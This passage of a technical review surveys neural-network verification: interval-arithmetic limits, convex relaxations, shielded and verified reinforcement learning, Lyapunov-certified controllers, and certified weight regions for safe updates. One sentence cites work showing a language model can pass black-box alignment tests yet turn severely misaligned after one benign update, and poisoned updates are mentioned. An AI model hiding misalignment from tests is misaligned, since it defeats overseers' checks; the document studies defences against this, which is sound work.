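*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves a result that seems to contradict the positive theorem. It concerns three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, where the output must be negative at the outer two and positive at 0. The points are 2 apart, so boxes of radius below 1 around them do not overlap, and the function 1 − |x| is robust at every such radius. Yet no feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its depth or width, allows IBP to prove all three points robust at every radius below 1.

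With one input, the proof needs only continuity and some bookkeeping. Suppose that such a network exists, with output f. Then f is negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right of it, so f(−1) = 0. Similarly, f(1) = 0. If any quantity g inside the network has the same value v at −1 and 1, then for some t < 1 the IBP interval for g over [−t, t] contains v. Taking g = f and v = 0 gives the contradiction.

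The proof follows the order in which the network computes. The input x has different values at −1 and 1, so there is nothing to check. Adding a constant or multiplying by one preserves the fact. Now let g be a sum, y + z. If y has different values at −1 and 1, let m be their average. By continuity, y still takes values on both sides of m at inputs slightly inside −1 and 1, so its interval contains m. Since y + z = v at both ends, the average of z's values there is v − m, and its interval contains v − m for the same reason. IBP adds the two intervals as if y and z could vary independently, so the interval for g contains m + (v − m) = v. If y instead has equal values at the two ends, then so does z. The fact already holds for both, and the larger of their two values of t works for the sum.

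The remaining case is g = ReLU(y). If v is positive, y also equals v at both ends, and the fact carries over from y to g. If v is zero, y is either negative at one end, and so also slightly inside it, or zero at both ends, so that the fact applies to y. Either way, the interval for y includes a number that is not positive, so the interval for g includes 0. Applied to the output f, the fact means that the IBP interval over [−t, t] contains 0 for some t below 1, so IBP fails to prove that f is positive at radius t.

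### Why both theorems are true

The theorems differ in what comes first, the network or the radius. For any one radius t below 1, a network with two ReLUs is enough:

```
h(x) = 1 − A·ReLU(x − t) − A·ReLU(−x − t),   with A = 1/(1 − t)
```

At t = 0.9, A is 10. Both units are off throughout the box around 0, so IBP gives exactly 1. On the box from 1.1 to 2.9, IBP gives a range from −19 to −1, and by symmetry it gives the same range on the box around −2. IBP therefore proves all three points at radius 0.9. At radius 0.95, the IBP lower bound around 0 falls to zero, so the proof fails, although the true minimum is 0.5. A network with t = 0.95 can be proved at that radius but not at radii slightly closer to 1, and A grows without limit as t approaches 1. So IBP can prove some network at each radius below 1, but no single network at all of them. The positive theorem likewise fixes δ first and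 allows a new, usually larger, network for each δ.

Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation of the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. It explains very little at a fixed radius, because the obstacle appears only as the boxes come close to touching. Their theorem about shallow networks is more relevant because it holds at a fixed radius. It concerns points at 2, 4, 6 and so on with alternating labels, and a radius α of at most 1. If there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, IBP cannot prove all of them robust on any ReLU network with one hidden layer, however wide. That is 8 points at radius 0.9 and 25 at radius 0.1. The output has to keep going up and down, and each ReLU that bends it stays active from there to the end of the line. The slopes of these units cancel in the function, but their absolute sizes add up in the interval bound. Deeper networks can clip a unit's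 output so that it is flat on both sides of a bend, like the slices in the positive theorem.

The three-point proof also assumes that the output is continuous, which is true only in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the positive theorem for finite-precision numbers. For any target function on inputs between −1 and 1, continuous or not, some floating-point network has interval bounds on every box that exactly equal the rounded target's minimum and maximum. If the three points are scaled to fit that range, a floating-point network can jump from negative to positive between two neighbouring numbers, and IBP can verify the points at every representable radius below the limit. The theorem covers ReLU and most other common activations, and even networks with no activation function,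 because rounding itself is nonlinear. It also addresses a flaw in the earlier construction, which needs weights too large for a computer to represent, but it too proves only that a network exists.

### Do tighter relaxations represent more?

If intervals are the obstacle, a tighter bound might remove it. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) investigates this with a stricter standard than the 2019 theorem, requiring the bounds to be exact on every box, with no tolerance δ. The paper covers continuous piecewise linear functions, the functions that ReLU networks compute. The strongest method it considers for bounding one unit at a time is the *triangle relaxation*, which encloses an unstable ReLU in the smallest possible convex region. *Multi-neuron relaxations* bound several ReLUs of a layer together.

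For functions of one input, the table shows whether every function of a given type has some ReLU network with exact bounds.

| Bounding method (Baader and colleagues, one input) | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no |
| CROWN with a fixed choice of lower line | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

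The tightness of a relaxation also affects how many networks it can bound exactly. To represent a convex function with n straight pieces, a single-layer network can make each of the n − 1 bends with a ReLU that switches on to the left or to the right. The triangle relaxation gives exact bounds for all 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations, while CROWN with its lower line fixed at zero does so for only one network of the corresponding form.

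With two inputs, no method that bounds ReLUs one at a time can give exact bounds for the larger of two numbers, whichever finite ReLU network computes it. On the box where x and y both run from 0 to 1, take the network max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). The difference x − y ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle's upper line is (x − y + 1)/2 and the bound on the whole expression is (x + y + 1)/2. At x = y = 1 this is 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. The proof for every other finite ReLU network uses a small neighbourhood of a point on the line x = y, in which each ReLU either switches exactly on that line or does not switch at all. There the one-ReLU formula can replace the whole network without loosening the bounds, and the formula's bounds are not exact. Since max never decreases in either input, evaluating it at two corners of the box gives its exact range, so the failure comes from the bounding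 method.

Multi-neuron relaxations give the exact upper bound for this example. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) lets the bound on ReLU(x − y) depend on y as well as on x − y. This gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y on the box, so y cancels and the upper bound is 1.

They also showed that no relaxation of this kind is exact for every network, even if it bounds each layer with the tightest possible convex region. In their example, two hidden units can reach the values (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). Because (1, 1) lies halfway between those two points, any convex region that contains them also contains it. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is 0 at (1, 1) and at least 1 at every reachable point, so the best lower bound the relaxation can give is 0 instead of 1. Scaling up the output weights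 can make this error arbitrarily large. Relaxations that span several layers have the same weakness unless they span the whole network.

Mao and colleagues proved that for any piecewise linear function and any one fixed input region, some network computes the function there and has exact layer-by-layer bounds. They contrast this with the failure of the triangle relaxation on max(x, y), but the comparison is uneven because that failure concerns exactness on every box, not on one fixed region. Their proof takes any network for the function and clips its output to the function's exact minimum and maximum over the region, which requires already knowing the values the verifier is supposed to find. On a single box, the same clipping also makes plain interval bounds exact.

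### Existence, size and training

Interval arithmetic therefore does not make the loss of accuracy unavoidable, at least at a fixed radius. But the positive theorem places no useful limit on the size of the network, and anyone who must keep a system verifiable by IBP has limited compute. IBP is quick on a CNN7, but nobody could run it on a network with 10¹⁴⁶⁶ units. If the size is capped, the theorem no longer guarantees that the class contains an accurate network. The construction also does not show how to get from the current version to a better one, which may have a different architecture and entirely different weights.

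There is also no efficient method that converts every network, even one that is already robust, into a near-equivalent one with tight interval bounds. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the positive theorem to sigmoid, tanh and most other common activations, then studied how hard the construction is. If a fast program could do this conversion, a single run of IBP on the new network would estimate the range of the original network's outputs. For outputs between 0 and 1, guessing ½ for both ends of the range is always accurate to within ½, but they showed that achieving any smaller tolerance is harder than the NP-complete problems, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

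This worst-case result does not prove that an accurate, provable network for photographs must be huge. Certified training also avoids the conversion problem, because it looks for a provable network directly and can succeed on networks that are easier than the worst case. Baader and colleagues concluded in 2019 that when certified training falls short, either the architecture is too small to contain a suitable network or the optimizer failed to find one. The accuracy figures are not enough to tell these causes apart, but the hBox experiment showed that the optimizer is at least part of the problem.

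That experiment also gives reason for caution about training with tighter bounds. The 2023 study suggests that the larger set of networks provable with such bounds could include better ones, if researchers can overcome the optimization problems. Mao and colleagues make a similar case for training with multi-neuron relaxations, but they leave practical algorithms to future work, and these relaxations take much longer to compute than intervals.

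## Controllers that are proved safe while they learn

Interval bounds work poorly on photographs partly because an image has thousands of input values. Many controllers have far fewer. A pendulum's state is an angle and a speed, and the state of a drone flying in a vertical plane has six values. But a proof about a controller is harder in another way. Each action changes the state from which the controller acts next, so the proof has to cover every state that the controller can bring about over many steps.

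In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, observes the results and adjusts its *policy*, the rule that chooses an action in each state. If the agent learns on a real machine, a bad policy can do damage during training, so proving only the final policy safe is not enough. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents REVEL, a learner with a safety proof for every intermediate policy.

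### A proof that leaves the network out

Consider a car on a straight road with a speed limit of 1. At each step the controller chooses an acceleration a, and the speed v changes to

```
v' = v + 0.1·a + w,   with w anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01
```

The term w stands for unpredictable disturbances. The formula describes the *worst-case dynamics*, which map each state and action to a set containing every possible next state. For example, at v = 0.8 with a = 0.5, the next speed lies between 0.84 and 0.86.

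An *inductive invariant* for a policy is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the policy never leads out of, even in the worst case. A policy with an invariant is safe for any number of steps, since it starts inside the set and each step keeps it there. For example, under the policy g(v) = 2·(1 − v) − 0.1, if the current speed v is at most 1, the next speed is at most v + 0.2·(1 − v), which is also at most 1. The set φ of all speeds up to 1 is therefore an invariant, so g is safe.

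REVEL uses such a policy as a shield, a simple controller that takes over when it cannot show that the learned controller's action is safe. The learned controller is a neural network f, and the combined policy is:

```
if every worst-case next state after f(s) lies in φ:   take f(s)
otherwise:                                             take g(s)
```

Suppose v = 0.9 and the network proposes an acceleration of 0.8. The next speed is at most 0.99, so the car accelerates as proposed. If the network proposes 1, the next speed could be 1.01, so the shield uses g(0.9) = 0.1 instead. Either way the next state lies in φ, so φ is an invariant for the combined policy too.

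The proof concerns only g and φ, and the check uses only the action the network proposes for the current state, so the proof stays valid after any update to the network. REVEL therefore never has to verify a neural network, but it has to run the check before every action.

It also requires the user to supply in advance a first shield with its invariant and a formula for the worst-case dynamics. For each test problem, Anderson and colleagues wrote a piecewise-linear model by hand from the physics, replacing sines and cosines with linear upper and lower bounds.

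### Lifting, updating and projecting

A fixed shield can limit what the network learns. If the proof for the first shield covered only speeds up to 0.5, the check would reject every action that might take the car faster, and the network would never learn to drive at 0.9. Earlier shielding methods had this limitation. REVEL improves both the shield and the network in a loop of three steps.

*Lifting* trains a neural network to imitate the current shield, which gives a combined policy that behaves much like the shield. *Updating* then improves the network by reinforcement learning while g and φ stay fixed. *Projecting* searches for a new shield that imitates the improved combined policy as closely as possible and has its own invariant. The next round starts from that shield.

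The shields form a verifiable model class. Each one divides the state space with straight cuts and applies one linear rule in each part. To project the combined policy onto this class, REVEL picks a part, cuts it in two, fits a safe linear rule to each half, and keeps the change if the new shield imitates the policy better.

The car example shows how REVEL fits a safe rule. Let the rule be k·(1 − v) − 0.1, with k = 2 for the first shield. The highest possible next speed is 1 − (1 − v)·(1 − 0.1·k), which stays at or below 1 for every k from 0 to 10. Suppose k has reached 9.5 and a gradient step can change it by up to 1. REVEL begins with the range from 8.5 to 10.5, finds unsafe rules above 10, and trims the range until it can prove every remaining rule safe. If the gradient step leads to 10.3, REVEL moves k back to 10. At v = 0.9, the shield with k = 10 accelerates by 0.9, the most the speed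 limit allows, whereas the first shield accelerated by 0.1.

The trimmed range is a certified parameter region, a set of weight values that are all proved to satisfy the property. REVEL computes a new region for each gradient step, so each region only has to be wide enough for one step. The proof uses abstract interpretation, a general method for bounding what a program can do. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic.

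Projection can lose some of what the network has learned, because a piecewise-linear shield may be unable to reproduce all of it. In the published algorithm, the next round starts from a network that imitates the shield, so the network has to relearn whatever the shield could not express.

### How often the shield acts

Anderson and colleagues also bound the *regret*, which here means the average cost of the successive shields minus the cost of the best possible shield:

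```
regret = O( σ·√(1/T + p) + β + L·ζ )
```

T is the number of rounds and p is the projection error. σ and β are the noise and bias of the estimated gradient, and L measures how quickly the true gradient changes as the policy changes. ζ is an upper bound on the probability that the shield acts at a given step.

Only the last term comes from shielding. When the shield acts, the action does not depend on the network, so the network learns nothing from that step. A shield that intervenes often therefore slows learning, even if its actions are good.

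The published proof mistakenly bounds one part of the error by a constant that does not shrink with ζ. The conclusion still holds, because the missing part of the gradient comes only from steps on which the shield acts, and the paper argues separately that each step contributes at most a fixed amount. A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the cost is a convex function of the policy, which is rarely true in control problems. The theorem also compares REVEL with the best piecewise-linear shield, so it does not show how far REVEL falls short of an unrestricted network.

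### Ten control problems

Anderson and colleagues measured that shortfall on ten benchmarks. In four of them, a car drives to a given position under a speed limit, with variants that add noise or a second dimension. The others include a pendulum, robots that must avoid an obstacle, and adaptive cruise control ("acc"), where a car follows another as closely as possible without hitting it. They ran each experiment with five random seeds. Each run had 100,000 to 400,000 interactions with the environment, during which REVEL built five new shields.

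The experiments compared REVEL with three alternatives. The first was DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradients), a standard learner without safety guarantees, with a penalty added for violations. The second was CPO (constrained policy optimization), which tries to keep the expected number of violations below a threshold. The third was REVEL with its first shield kept fixed.

REVEL's cost was similar to or lower than DDPG's on seven of the ten benchmarks and slightly higher on two. REVEL did better than CPO on four and slightly worse on two, and it beat the fixed shield on four, by a wide margin on noisy-road and mountain-car. Any performance penalty relative to an unconstrained learner was therefore small, but Anderson and colleagues published the costs only as curves, which don't give exact percentages. The comparison was uneven, because REVEL had a safe initial shield and a model of the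 dynamics, which DDPG and CPO don't use.

The table gives the average number of safety violations per run for the two learners without a proof, and the time REVEL spent on each kind of update.

| Benchmark (Anderson and colleagues) | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL, network updates | REVEL, shield updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mountain-car | 0 | 3.6 | 32 min | 89 min |
| road | 0 | 0 | 16 min | 157 min |
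| road-2d | 113.4 | 70.8 | 17 min | 325 min |
| noisy-road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 16 min | 213 min |
| noisy-road-2d | 107.4 | 0 | 16 min | 425 min |
| obstacle | 12.4 | 1.0 | 72 min | 464 min |
| obstacle2 | 96 | 118.6 | 73 min | 361 min |
| pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 22 min | 2 min |
| acc | 4 | 673 | 18 min | 1 min |
| car-racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 73 min | 265 min |

DDPG and CPO each violated the safety property on eight of the ten benchmarks. In the cruise-control example, both braked too late and hit the car in front. The fixed shield braked earliest, while REVEL closed the gap sooner and still avoided a crash. REVEL's guarantee in these experiments covered a fixed number of steps from any state in φ, which is weaker than a true invariant's unlimited guarantee.

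Shields took an average of 87% of the computing time on the eight benchmarks other than pendulum and acc, whose safety properties are simple. To justify avoiding network verification, Anderson and colleagues report that the best verifiers of the time could not verify a single network from their benchmarks within half an hour. But the loop was still slow, since a new shield on the obstacle benchmark took about an hour and a half.

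### Learned models and decision trees

REVEL's worst-case model is fixed and hand-built. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) introduces SPICE, a system that instead learns its model from the agent's experience. Before each action, SPICE approximates the learned model near the current state by a linear formula with an error term. It then works backwards from the safety constraint to find which sequences of actions are safe for the next few steps. The condition it computes for those actions is called a *weakest precondition*, the least restrictive condition that still guarantees the result.

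For the car at v = 0.9 and a horizon of two steps, the first acceleration must be at most 0.9 and the two accelerations must add up to at most 0.8. If the network proposes 1, SPICE takes the nearest safe value, 0.9, and brakes slightly at the next step. SPICE needs no hand-made shield, but its error term is valid only with high probability, and its first policy acts without protection because no data exist yet. In the experiments, SPICE performed comparably to purely neural methods and had far fewer violations on average, but it did not eliminate them.

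*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also updates the shield as the agent learns about its environment, and again estimating the model and updating the shield take the most computation. More cautious estimates did not always make the agent safer. In an aircraft problem, the shield kept the agent on the first route that looked fairly safe, although there may have been a safer one it hadn't explored. Other work on shields includes *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

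A learner also does not need a shield if its whole policy belongs to a class that is easy to verify. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees, which compare one state variable at a time with a threshold, dividing the state space into boxes with one action each. The verifier takes the set of all possible starting states and follows it step by step through the tree and the dynamics, splitting the set wherever the tree does. If some states become unsafe, VESPA traces them back to earlier states, starts half of the next training episodes there, and verifies the new tree.

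On CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of a target of 200. The same loop without counterexamples needed ten rounds to get as far as VESPA did in two. On MountainCarContinuous, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps from every starting position. The intermediate trees have no guarantee, so VESPA suits training in simulation.

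König and colleagues also found that average performance is a poor guide to safety. None of their CartPole policies with near-perfect scores was proved safe for all 200 steps, and one was proved safe for only the first 27. The verifier's bounds may have become too loose after that, so the result does not show that the policy fails at step 28.

Verifiers can now handle small neural controllers too, if the proof has to cover only a limited number of steps. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) reports proofs over 80 steps for keeping a car in its lane, while the other methods in its comparison reached at most 8. For a drone moving in three dimensions, the proof covered 15 steps, compared with 4. The drone also stayed safe in tests over whole episodes, but no proof covers the later steps.

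### A quantity that falls at every step

Engineers can prove something about unlimited time by checking a single step, if they find a *Lyapunov function*. This is a function V of the state that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. It behaves like the energy of a pendulum that friction brings to rest. Let B be a box of states, ρ a threshold, κ a small positive rate, and x' the state that follows x. The condition is:

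```
for every state x in B:
    V(x) ≥ ρ,   or   ( V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)  and  x' is in B )
```

If the condition holds, the states in B with V below ρ form an inductive invariant. From any of these states, each step multiplies V by at most 1 − κ, so the system approaches the target. These states therefore belong to the *region of attraction*, the set of all states from which the system approaches the target. The guarantee is more useful when the proved region is larger.

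A one-variable example shows why the condition has two alternatives. Let x' = 1.1·x + u, so that x drifts away from 0 without control. The controller sets u = −0.3·x, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2. Take V(x) = |x|, κ = 0.01, ρ = 1.8 and the box from −3 to 3. For |x| up to 2/3, the next state is 0.8·x. Above x = 2/3 the controller is at its limit and the next state is 1.1·x − 0.2, which is at most 0.99·x as long as x is no more than about 1.81. The condition therefore holds wherever V is at most ρ. At x = 2.5 the next state is at least 2.55 whatever the controller does, but V is above ρ there, so the condition doesn't require V to decrease.

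Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain the reason for this form in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial for control engineers. The classical theorem states its condition only for the states with V below ρ, a set that usually has a curved boundary, while the verifier accepts only boxes. The "or" lets the verifier check a whole box without requiring V to decrease at states where no controller could make it decrease.

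The tutorial gives similar conditions for other guarantees. The example still stays within its region if an unknown push moves the state at each step, as long as the push is at most κ·ρ, or 0.018. A *barrier function* is enough when the system only has to stay out of danger and doesn't have to settle at a target.

### Splitting the state space during training

The controller and the Lyapunov function can both be neural networks, trained together. The usual method, counterexample-guided training, searches for states that violate the Lyapunov condition and trains on them. As with adversarial training for images, the resulting network can have no known counterexamples and still take a verifier hours to check.

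Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) applied certified training to this problem in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*. Their method, CT-BaB, computes an upper bound on the violation over a whole box of states and trains the networks to reduce that bound to zero. It uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and a CROWN bound for the output.

Certified training for images bounds the network's output over a small box around each image, but here the boxes have to cover every state in B. Interval arithmetic gives bounds that are too loose. In the one-variable example, for x between 1 and 1.8, it bounds V(x') − 0.99·V(x) by 1.78 − 0.99 = 0.79, although the true maximum is −0.002. Near x = 1.8, it would need boxes no wider than about 0.002 to show that the difference is negative. Linear bounds keep the dependence on x in both terms and find the exact maximum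 on this interval. Linear bounds also fail over the whole range from −3 to 3, but they can succeed if the verifier splits the range at −1.8, 0 and 1.8.

CT-BaB finds its cuts during training. It starts with a grid of some 12,000 to 58,000 boxes. After each pass through them, it halves every box whose bound is still positive, in the direction that lowers the loss most. The weights keep changing, so a box that passed earlier can fail later, and CT-BaB then splits it as well. The loss is:

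```
loss = average over boxes of
         [ max(0, bound + m) + λ·max(0, attack + m) ]
       + region term
```

Here m is a small safety margin, and "attack" is the largest violation that a gradient search finds in the box, weighted by λ = 0.0001. The region term penalises the networks when too few states have V below ρ. Without it, training could satisfy the condition by making V large almost everywhere, and the proof would be valid but cover almost no states.

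On the planar drone with six state variables, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million during training, and the bounds proved 95.6% of them by the end. α,β-CROWN then checks the finished networks. It starts from the boxes CT-BaB made during training instead of the whole region, and further splits the boxes that are still unproved.

### Region of attraction and verification time

Shi and colleagues compared CT-BaB with the best earlier controllers that had the same kind of proof. In the table, the earlier figures come from the counterexample-guided method of Yang and colleagues (2024), except those for the cart-pole, which come from Wu and colleagues (2023). Region sizes are volumes in the units of the state variables, so they can be compared only within a row.

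| System (Shi and colleagues) | State variables | Earlier time to verify | Earlier region | CT-BaB time to verify | CT-BaB region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 33 s | 239 | 1.8 s | 505 |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 39 s | 18.3 | 3.0 s | 20.8 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 2.2 min | 0.037 | 2.7 s | 1.35 |
| Planar drone, state known | 6 | 1.1 h | 3.29 | 49 s | 54.4 |
| Planar drone, state estimated | 8 | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

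In the last row, the drone has to estimate its state from a distance sensor. The eight variables are four state values and the four errors in estimating them.

The 164-fold larger region in that row is only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction, because the increase is spread over eight dimensions. The region fills only about 0.1% of the box that Shi and colleagues set out to cover, compared with 1% for the drone with a known state and 88% for the pendulum.

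The speedup comes from networks that are easier to verify and from reusing the boxes, in proportions that depend on the system. For the drone with a known state, verification takes 144 seconds from scratch and 49 seconds with the boxes, compared with 1.1 hours before, so the easier networks account for most of the gain. For the cart-pole, it takes 68 seconds from scratch and 2.7 seconds with the boxes, compared with 2.2 minutes before. On the largest system, the whole speedup comes from the boxes, since the check did not finish in 12 hours without them. Li and colleagues report that certified training has an advantage of a factor of 5 on the planar drone, rather than 80, but do not state which version of the drone they mean.

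For the drone with a known state, CT-BaB needed 1.5 hours in total, compared with 1.24 for the earlier method. On the largest system, CT-BaB needed 2.8 hours, while the earlier method needed 9. CT-BaB verifies only the finished controller, so the developer must verify it again after each update. This takes less than a minute for the smaller drone and about 50 minutes for the larger one.

Shi and colleagues compared CT-BaB only with other certified controllers, so we don't know how much performance it loses relative to an unconstrained controller. The controllers are very small, with eight units in each hidden layer.

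### Why these proofs were possible

All these systems have few state variables. Halving a box along every dimension gives 256 pieces for eight variables, but 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image. CT-BaB splits boxes only where necessary, yet the verifier still checked 2.7 billion boxes for the largest drone. Shi and colleagues warn that verification may become impossible when the state has too many dimensions, and they suggest also splitting on the networks' internal units.

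Every case with a full proof also had a formula for the dynamics. REVEL can check an action without using any information about the network because the formula bounds what the action will do. The guarantee holds only while the formula is accurate, so it does not cover a drone that carries an extra load or a car that meets a stronger gust than the formula allows. Anderson and colleagues warn that a user who describes the environment or the safety property wrongly may trust an unsafe system. SPICE learns the model, so nobody has to write it by hand, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

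The third condition is that someone can write down the safety property. "Stay below the speed limit" and "return to hovering" can be written as inequalities in a few measured quantities, but nobody knows how to write most of the requirements for a general-purpose system that way.

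## Certified regions of weights within which updates may move

Before each gradient step, REVEL trims a range of shield parameters until it can prove every remaining value safe. Other researchers certify a region of a neural network's weights and use it for many training steps. The usual alternative is testing, but test results for one version may not hold for the next. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows that a language model can pass all standard black-box alignment tests, which examine only its outputs, and still become severely misaligned after one benign update.

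### Locally invariant domains

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call such a region a *locally invariant domain*. The definition starts from a trained network with weights θ, a task, a score φ for which lower is better, and a limit δ. The domain is a connected set T of weight vectors that contains θ and satisfies:

```
for every θ' in T:   average of φ(θ', x, y) over the task ≤ δ
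```

In the experiments, φ is one minus accuracy, so δ = 0.1 means that every network in T classifies at least 90% of the task's inputs correctly. This accuracy is an average over all the inputs the task could produce, including ones nobody has collected.

The set that contains only θ satisfies the definition but allows no updates, so the aim is to find the largest domain. Searching over connected sets of every shape is intractable, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restrict T to simple shapes such as boxes and zonotopes. A box gives each weight its own lower and upper limit. A *zonotope* is the set of points reached from a centre by adding fixed directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Unlike a box, it can lie at an angle to the weight axes. The algorithms they ran use boxes.

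They also replace the exact worst case over the box with an IBP bound. In certified training only the inputs vary, but here the weights vary too, so each product multiplies two ranges. If a weight has centre w and radius r, and its input has centre z and radius s, the product lies within

```
w·z  ±  ( |w|·s + r·|z| + r·s )
```

For a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 and an input between 0.5 and 1.5, this rule bounds their product between 0.35 and 1.65. The true range is 0.45 to 1.65, so the rule is sound but slightly loose. The rule takes at most four times the computation of an ordinary pass through the network.

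### The room around the toy networks

Take the rewritten toy network, in which both hidden units equal x1, and add a bias to each unit that can lie anywhere between −β and β. Over the input box, x1 is at least 0.5, so each hidden unit is at least 0.5 − β and the margin is at least

```
2·(0.5 − β) − 0.5  =  0.5 − 2β
```

Interval bounds therefore certify every update that keeps both biases less than 0.25 from zero. They certify no region for the original weights, because the lower bound is −0.5 even if neither bias moves.

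The original network has just as much room, because x2 cancels in a linear bound, which again gives 0.5 − 2β. For the networks in between, with h1 = x1 + a·x2 and h2 = x1 − a·x2, the interval bound is 0.5 − a − 2β, so the biases can move by up to 0.25 − a/2, which is zero at a = 0.5 and grows as certified training shrinks a. Training for provability therefore also gives updates more room, as long as the same kind of bound certifies the region. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did not use certified training, so their experiments don't show how large this effect is in bigger networks. They also vary only the weights and keep each input fixed, so their guarantees cover accuracy but not local robustness.

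In the toy network, moving b1 to −0.4 with b2 at zero is safe, and so is moving b2 to −0.4 with b1 at zero. No certified box can contain both points, because it would also contain the corner where both biases are −0.4, and there the margin can fall to −0.3. A zonotope slanted along the line between the two points can include both and leave out the corner.

### Searching for the largest box

The search adjusts the limits of the box to increase

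```
size of box  +  λ · (δ − worst-case score from IBP)
```

and adjusts the multiplier λ at the same time. While the box satisfies the limit, λ falls and the size term widens the box. If the box grows too large, λ rises until shrinking it pays off. In the toy case, a half-width of 0.1 leaves a bound of 0.3 to spare, so the box grows, and a half-width of 0.3 gives a bound of −0.1, so it shrinks. This is a *primal-dual* method, which means that it adjusts the solution and the price of breaking the constraint in turn.

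Accuracy jumps when a predicted label changes, so gradient methods cannot optimize it directly. The search instead uses the average probability that the network gives the correct label. A final IBP run then computes the guaranteed accuracy for the finished box. The certificate depends only on that run, so it remains valid even if the search stops at a poor point and leaves the box smaller than it could be.

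The largest box is not always the most useful. In one run the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best accuracy on the next task had appeared early. The size measure increases when any weight can move more freely, even one that hardly affects the output, and the search tends to freeze the weights that matter most. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save boxes along the way, certify each one and choose among them during later training. The best choice depends on the next task. In the toy network, one certified box might let b1 fall almost to −0.45 while b2 stays above −0.05, and another might do the reverse.

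### Why the source of the update doesn't matter

When a training step produces new weights, the method projects them onto the box by moving each weight outside its limits to the nearest limit. If the toy box has half-width 0.24 and a gradient step would set b1 = −0.4 and b2 = 0.1, the projection changes b1 to −0.24 and leaves b2 at 0.1.

The proof covers every set of weights in the box, however training arrived there. The proposed update can come from gradient descent, from a method for tuning language models to human preferences, or from data that an attacker has poisoned. For the same reason, the certificate does not guarantee anything about performance on the new task, and even leaving the weights unchanged satisfies the definition.

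The guarantee fails if someone skips the projection, as anyone who downloads a model's weights could. This is easy to detect by comparing each weight with its lower and upper bounds. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a publisher could use such regions to support its terms of use. They also cite US Food and Drug Administration guidance that allows planned updates to medical software if the maker can show beforehand that the updates will be safe. Some proposals replace the box with a ball of weights whose radius is derived from a Lipschitz bound with respect to the weights.

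### Why the guarantee is only probable

The definition refers to the whole task, but a developer has only a sample of it. With N independent examples and a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the sample average is likely to fall below the true one. With probability at least 1 − p, the true worst-case score is at most

```
worst-case score on the sample  +  √( ln(1/p) / 2N )
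```

At 95% confidence, the last term is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.2 for 10,000. A box that guarantees 90% accuracy on 1,000 examples therefore guarantees about 86% on the task. With a single example, the certified box could be huge, but the last term would exceed 100 points, so the box would guarantee nothing about accuracy on the task. Scores with no upper limit, such as cross-entropy, have to be clipped before the bound applies.

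The inequality requires examples that influenced neither the network nor the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for examples held out from training, but their printed algorithm passes the task's training data to the search. To get the stated confidence, a developer needs to compute the final certificate on fresh examples. That certificate still covers only inputs from the same source as those examples.

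### Old tasks kept and new tasks learned

The experiments concern *continual learning*, in which a network learns tasks one after another and tends to forget earlier ones. Researchers use three versions of the problem. In the *task-incremental* version, the network is told which task each input belongs to. In the *domain-incremental* version, it answers the same question, such as "odd or even?", about new kinds of input. In the *class-incremental* version, it must choose among all the classes seen so far. After each task, the method certifies a box of weights for that task and intersects it with the earlier boxes, to keep the weights in a region that protects every task learned so far.

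On MNIST, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues divided the digits into five pairs and trained a small convolutional network on them in turn. Every method did well in the task-incremental version. In the other two, average accuracy fell as tasks accumulated, and the certified method remained competitive with standard methods that have no guarantee. These include elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for old tasks, and learning without forgetting (LwF), which trains the new version to imitate the old one's outputs. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar, but the certified method updated only a small classifier on top of a frozen, pre-trained network. In the domain-incremental version, it was consistently more accurate than the baselines, although its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the baselines achieved in practice.

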